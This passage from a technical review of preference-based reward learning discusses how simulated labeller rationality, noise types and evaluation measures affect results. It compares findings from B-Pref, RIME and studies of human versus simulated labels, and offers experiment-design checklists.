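Labellers with the correct belief about how often the agent moved at random gave the best result in three of the four columns. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it did better with a labeller who thought it never moved at random, so accurate beliefs aren't always best in practice.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real people by asking participants to compare videos of fast and cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After checks on attention and quality, each group had 46 people. Those who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

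The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, which makes it harder to estimate the size of the effect in an ordinary dataset. Watching a crash may also have made people value safety more, whatever they thought of the car. Still, the result suggests that comparisons are more vulnerable to mistaken expectations than Ghosal and colleagues hoped, because labellers may think about what happens after the clip ends.

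Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limitations and, when training and labelling happen together, regularly showing them how the current version behaves.

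## Checking whether a result depends on the rationality settings

A method that works best at one rationality level may do no better than its rivals at another. Authors can check for this by repeating an experiment under different settings:

1. Vary the actual β and the assumed β separately.
2. Report the noise rate in every condition, and hold it constant when comparing kinds of error.
3. Repeat the main comparison with at least one other kind of error, such as random flips.
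4. If the method chooses its own questions, compare it with random choice at every setting.
5. Report several measures of success, including the true reward lost.

Readers can use the same list to judge a published result.

### A grid with nine cells

A small grid needs three actual and three assumed values of β. The noise rates in the table below are for an equal mix of comparisons with gaps of 0.5, 1 and 3.

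| Actual β (noise rate) | Assumed β = 0.5 | Assumed β = 1 | Assumed β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (33%) | Careless labeller, correct assumption | Mild overestimate | Severe overestimate, where mistakes mislead most |
| 1 (23%) | Mild underestimate | Usual default, correct here | Fivefold overestimate |
| 5 (3%) | Severe underestimate, which wastes information | Usual default with a careful labeller | Careful labeller, correct assumption |

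Only the learner's assumption changes along a row, and only the labeller changes down a column. A column therefore covers the case where a team builds a system and then hires labellers who are more or less careful than the team expected.

The rows also test the experiment itself. Skalse and Abate proved for demonstrations that a wrong positive β doesn't change how the learner ranks policies, and the rescaling argument gives the same result for comparisons. With one labeller, plenty of data and freely scaled rewards, all three cells in a row should therefore produce the same behaviour. If they don't, there may be too little data, a bug, or something that fixes the scale. Lee and colleagues partly limit the scale in the B-Pref learners by keeping the learned reward for each step between −1 and 1. In language-model training, the penalty for moving away from the starting model fixes the scale,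 so authors should retune its strength in every cell. Otherwise, differences within the row will mostly reflect a stronger or weaker penalty.

With ten random seeds per cell, the grid takes 90 training runs. Adding random question choice as a baseline doubles this to 180, and repeating everything with random flips at the same three noise rates doubles it again to 360. A team that can't do this many runs could test only the four corners and the centre, which takes 50 runs for one method and one kind of error. If the questions are fixed in advance, the cells in a row can share labels, which makes the comparison between them more precise.

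Larger grids of settings are practical when each run takes little compute. Bajgar and colleagues tested wrong β values with 1,440 combinations of settings and seeds, which is feasible in a small gridworld but not for a large language model.

### Why one kind of error isn't enough

Two labellers with the same noise rate can have very different effects on a learner. Li and colleagues, who designed the labeller that flips the closest comparisons, tested this with RIME. RIME detects wrong labels and was built to handle random flips. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs, with 30% of labels flipped in each case.

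| Which labels are wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 ± 177 | 473 ± 83 | 313 ± 194 |
| Pairs with the closest predicted rewards | 498 ± 130 | 182 ± 114 | 195 ± 118 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 517 ± 228 | 381 ± 106 | 214 ± 135 |

Errors on close comparisons cut HalfCheetah's reward by more than half. On Walker they seemed to do less harm than random flips, although the runs varied too much to be sure. The differences on Quadruped are also unclear. With a standard deviation of 170, the averages would have to be about 150 apart to differ by two standard errors, even with ten runs per condition.

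Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that do not try to detect wrong labels. Across their noise settings, RIME was not the best method in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time. Only the HalfCheetah figure therefore suggests that RIME was worse than the other three, although Li and colleagues present all three figures as evidence against it.

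### How the labeller changed B-Pref's results

Lee and colleagues compared two learning algorithms on four simulated robot tasks, with ten runs for each of their six labellers. PrefPPO is their version of the 2017 backflip method and learns only from the robot's recent behaviour. PEBBLE also reuses older behaviour, recalculating the rewards for that behaviour whenever the reward function changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, particularly those with a robot arm.

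Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two labellers that make random errors. An experiment with only the Oracle labeller would have missed this weakness.

On Quadruped, the hardest walking task, the learners did better with Skip and Equal than with Oracle, the perfect labeller. Ties probably help because they show that a gap is small, whereas a learner that assumes β = 1 tends to overestimate the gaps behind Oracle's consistent choices.

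The advantage of Skip is harder to explain. The algorithm skips pairs in which both clips earn little reward, although Lee and colleagues describe it as skipping similar behaviours. Removing those pairs may focus training on more useful behaviour.

This benchmark varies the labeller but not the learner's assumption, so it fills only part of one column of the grid. It can't show how much assuming a different β would reduce the damage with Stoc.

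### Choosing a measure

Researchers often measure a reward function by the share of comparisons it gets right. This can be misleading even with perfect test labels. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe result and a gamble with an even chance of a win or a loss.

| Reward function | Loss | Safe result | Win | Pairs in the right order | Agent's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
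| True | 0 | 1 | 10 | 3 of 3 | Gamble | 0 |
| Learned, wrong sizes | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 of 3 | Safe result | 4 |
| Learned, one pair reversed | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 2 of 3 | Gamble | 0 |

The gamble's true average value is 5. The second reward function puts every pair in the right order but gives the gamble a value of only 1.5, so the agent gives up 4 points of reward. The third puts a pair in the wrong order but still leads to the best choice.

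If 23% of the test labels are wrong, even the true reward function will match only 77% of them. In a simulation, researchers can avoid this problem by testing against the true rewards.

Accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes results for eight strong reward models, each used to train a language model with PPO. The reward models' accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%, but the trained models' average scores ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. The language model trained with the least accurate reward model scored highest. These results suggest that accuracy is not much help in choosing among good reward models, though the differences in score are too small to show that higher accuracy is harmful.

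*R-Align* (2026) similarly found that, for reward models that write out their reasons, accuracy only weakly predicted performance after training. A score that also reflected whether those reasons were sound predicted performance much better, with a correlation of 0.95 on the HelpSteer3 data.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why some wrong rankings do more harm than others. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each answer's log-weight, which determines its probability, changes at a rate of

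probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a language model gives a bad answer with reward 0 69% of the time, an adequate answer with reward 0.6 30% of the time, and an excellent answer with reward 1 the remaining 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.19. The adequate answer's log-weight grows at a rate of 0.123 and the excellent answer's at 0.008, so training can get stuck on the adequate answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the adequate answer a reward of 0, only the excellent answer gains weight. This error makes the reward model less accurate but can help the language model reach the best answer sooner.

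Errors can also be harmless if they affect answers that the model almost never gives. Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure for how harmful each error is. The adjusted versions usually predicted training results better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

The size of the learned rewards also affects training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to most of the starting model's answers, even if it ranks them perfectly. Overestimating β can bring the scores closer together. Assuming β = 5 instead of 1 divides every learned gap by five without changing accuracy, so training will slow down unless the training code rescales the rewards.

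Even regret needs a careful definition. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) simulated a person who chooses which kind of feedback to give, with a rationality level for that choice. The learner assumed levels from 0 to 10. One measure was the distance between the learner's beliefs and those it would have held at the correct level, which is zero by definition when the assumption is correct. The other was expected regret, which was not always lowest at the correct level.

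The result may depend on how the experiment averaged regret over the learner's beliefs. In the earlier example with two equally likely possibilities, suppose the actual β is 0.5 and the learner acts on a reward function drawn at random from its beliefs. It will choose correctly 53% of the time if it assumes β = 0.5 and 62% if it assumes β = 5, so overconfidence looks like an advantage. If the learner instead acts on the more likely possibility, it is right 62% of the time in both cases. Authors should therefore calculate regret from the decision their system would make.

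### Whether simulated labellers predict results with people

In early comparisons on Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of error-free simulated labels, or slightly worse. Human labels worked better on the driving game Enduro because the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, which helped the agent learn.

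In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), similar attempts to encourage progress led to misaligned reward functions on Breakout and Pong, where human labels gave clearly worse results than simulated ones. Human labels also did worse on Montezuma's Revenge, which is very sensitive to labelling errors, and did better only on Beamrider.

The most detailed comparison is by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using labels from either people or an error-free program. In each of ten rounds, 50 people compared each of 200 pairs of clips, and could also call a tie or say they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, and the learner used 100 of the labelled pairs per round. Overall, 2,033 people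 gave about 280,000 answers.

The table shows the true reward each robot earned, divided by the reward earned by a robot trained directly on the true reward function. The last round of labelling came at step 190,000.

| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to 190,000 | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
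| 190,000 to 500,000 | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The two sets of labels gave almost the same results until the last round, after which the robots trained on simulated labels did better. But the robots had been producing different clips since the first round, so the two sets of labels were no longer for the same clips.

Metcalf and colleagues made the comparison fairer by training robots on the first round alone, where people and the program labelled the same pairs. Human labels gave better results than the program's on all three tasks, with scores of 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking, and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. The two sets of labels matched on only 58% to 75% of these pairs, depending on the task. They suggest that the human labels worked better because people called ties, which the program never did. This explanation fits the B-Pref result for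 the Equal labeller.

Agreement between people was a poor guide to how useful their labels were. It rose from 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, yet human labels did relatively worse at the end. Metcalf and colleagues suggest in one place that labelling became harder as the robot improved, and in another that it became easier. People may have agreed on a standard that differed from the benchmark's reward function; for example, the robot they trained to walk ended up running.

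Training only on the pairs with the highest agreement didn't reliably help either. Metcalf and colleagues tested this on the first round by choosing 100 pairs in three ways.

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs did better than pairs filtered for agreement on two tasks, and the difference on the third was within the variation between runs. Filtering may remove the close comparisons that help a learner estimate the size of a gap. But only 173 pairs were usable, so the highest and lowest groups shared 27 of them, which makes the differences harder to interpret.

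Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated labels are good enough for developing and comparing methods. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they used a single learning algorithm and so can't show whether the algorithm that performs best with simulated labels also performs best with human ones. A majority vote of 50 people is also far more reliable than the single answer most datasets have. If each person independently picked the better clip 60% of the time, the majority would be right over 90% of the time.

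Newer studies have found fairly small average differences between results with simulated labels and results with human ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human labels over seven robot datasets. Most of the difference comes from one walking dataset, where the score fell from 108 to 91. Without that dataset, the averages are 73.7 and 72.9. Two other datasets have the same simulated score and standard deviation as each other, which may be a copying error.

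Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, tested whether a method that does better with simulated ratings also does better with human ratings. Their method, R4, learns from ratings of single clips. It beat an older rating method with simulated ratings, and again with ratings from eight people on two robot tasks. This is encouraging, though a comparison of two methods with eight people is a small test. The people rated quite differently from the simulation, using between 4 and 12 rating levels and often giving different ratings to clips with similar true rewards.

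Labeller quality affected how the methods compared in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which tested 50 people on three visual tasks. One version of its method, which learned from each person separately, beat the older GUIDE method when the feedback came from the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests. Another version, which combined people's judgements by voting, did best both with those 15 and with all 50.

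Some apparent human errors reflect differences in taste. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers could see each clip's true total reward while they compared robot movements. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. Showing the totals probably made their labels more like a simulated labeller's, so the experiment may understate how much human and simulated labels usually differ.

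Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

### Signs of a fragile result

Several features of an experiment suggest that its result might not survive a change of settings:

- **It uses a single β.** *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) simulates all its labels at β = 1, using a reward model trained on real human feedback. This is more defensible than an arbitrary value, because training on human choices adjusts the rewards to roughly match how consistent those people were. But it still tests only one level of reliability.
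- **It doesn't state the scale of the rewards.** If one 50-step clip earns 0.1 more per step than another, the gap is 5, and a labeller with β = 1 picks the worse clip 0.7% of the time. If all the rewards are ten times smaller, the same labeller picks it 38% of the time. Without the scale or the noise rate, β = 1 could describe either labeller.
- **It uses the same β to generate and interpret the answers.** This is a reasonable first test, but it leaves out errors in the learner's model of people. In *Human irrationality*, those errors mattered far more than which bias the simulated person had. Before turning to real people's answers, Knox and colleagues ran such a test, letting each of their two models of preference learn from its own simulated answers in 100 random environments.
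- **It treats an error-free labeller as the best case.** *SENIOR* (2025) uses one on six robot-arm tasks and describes the set-up as giving an upper limit on performance. The Quadruped result and the first round of human labels both show that a labeller who declares ties can do better.
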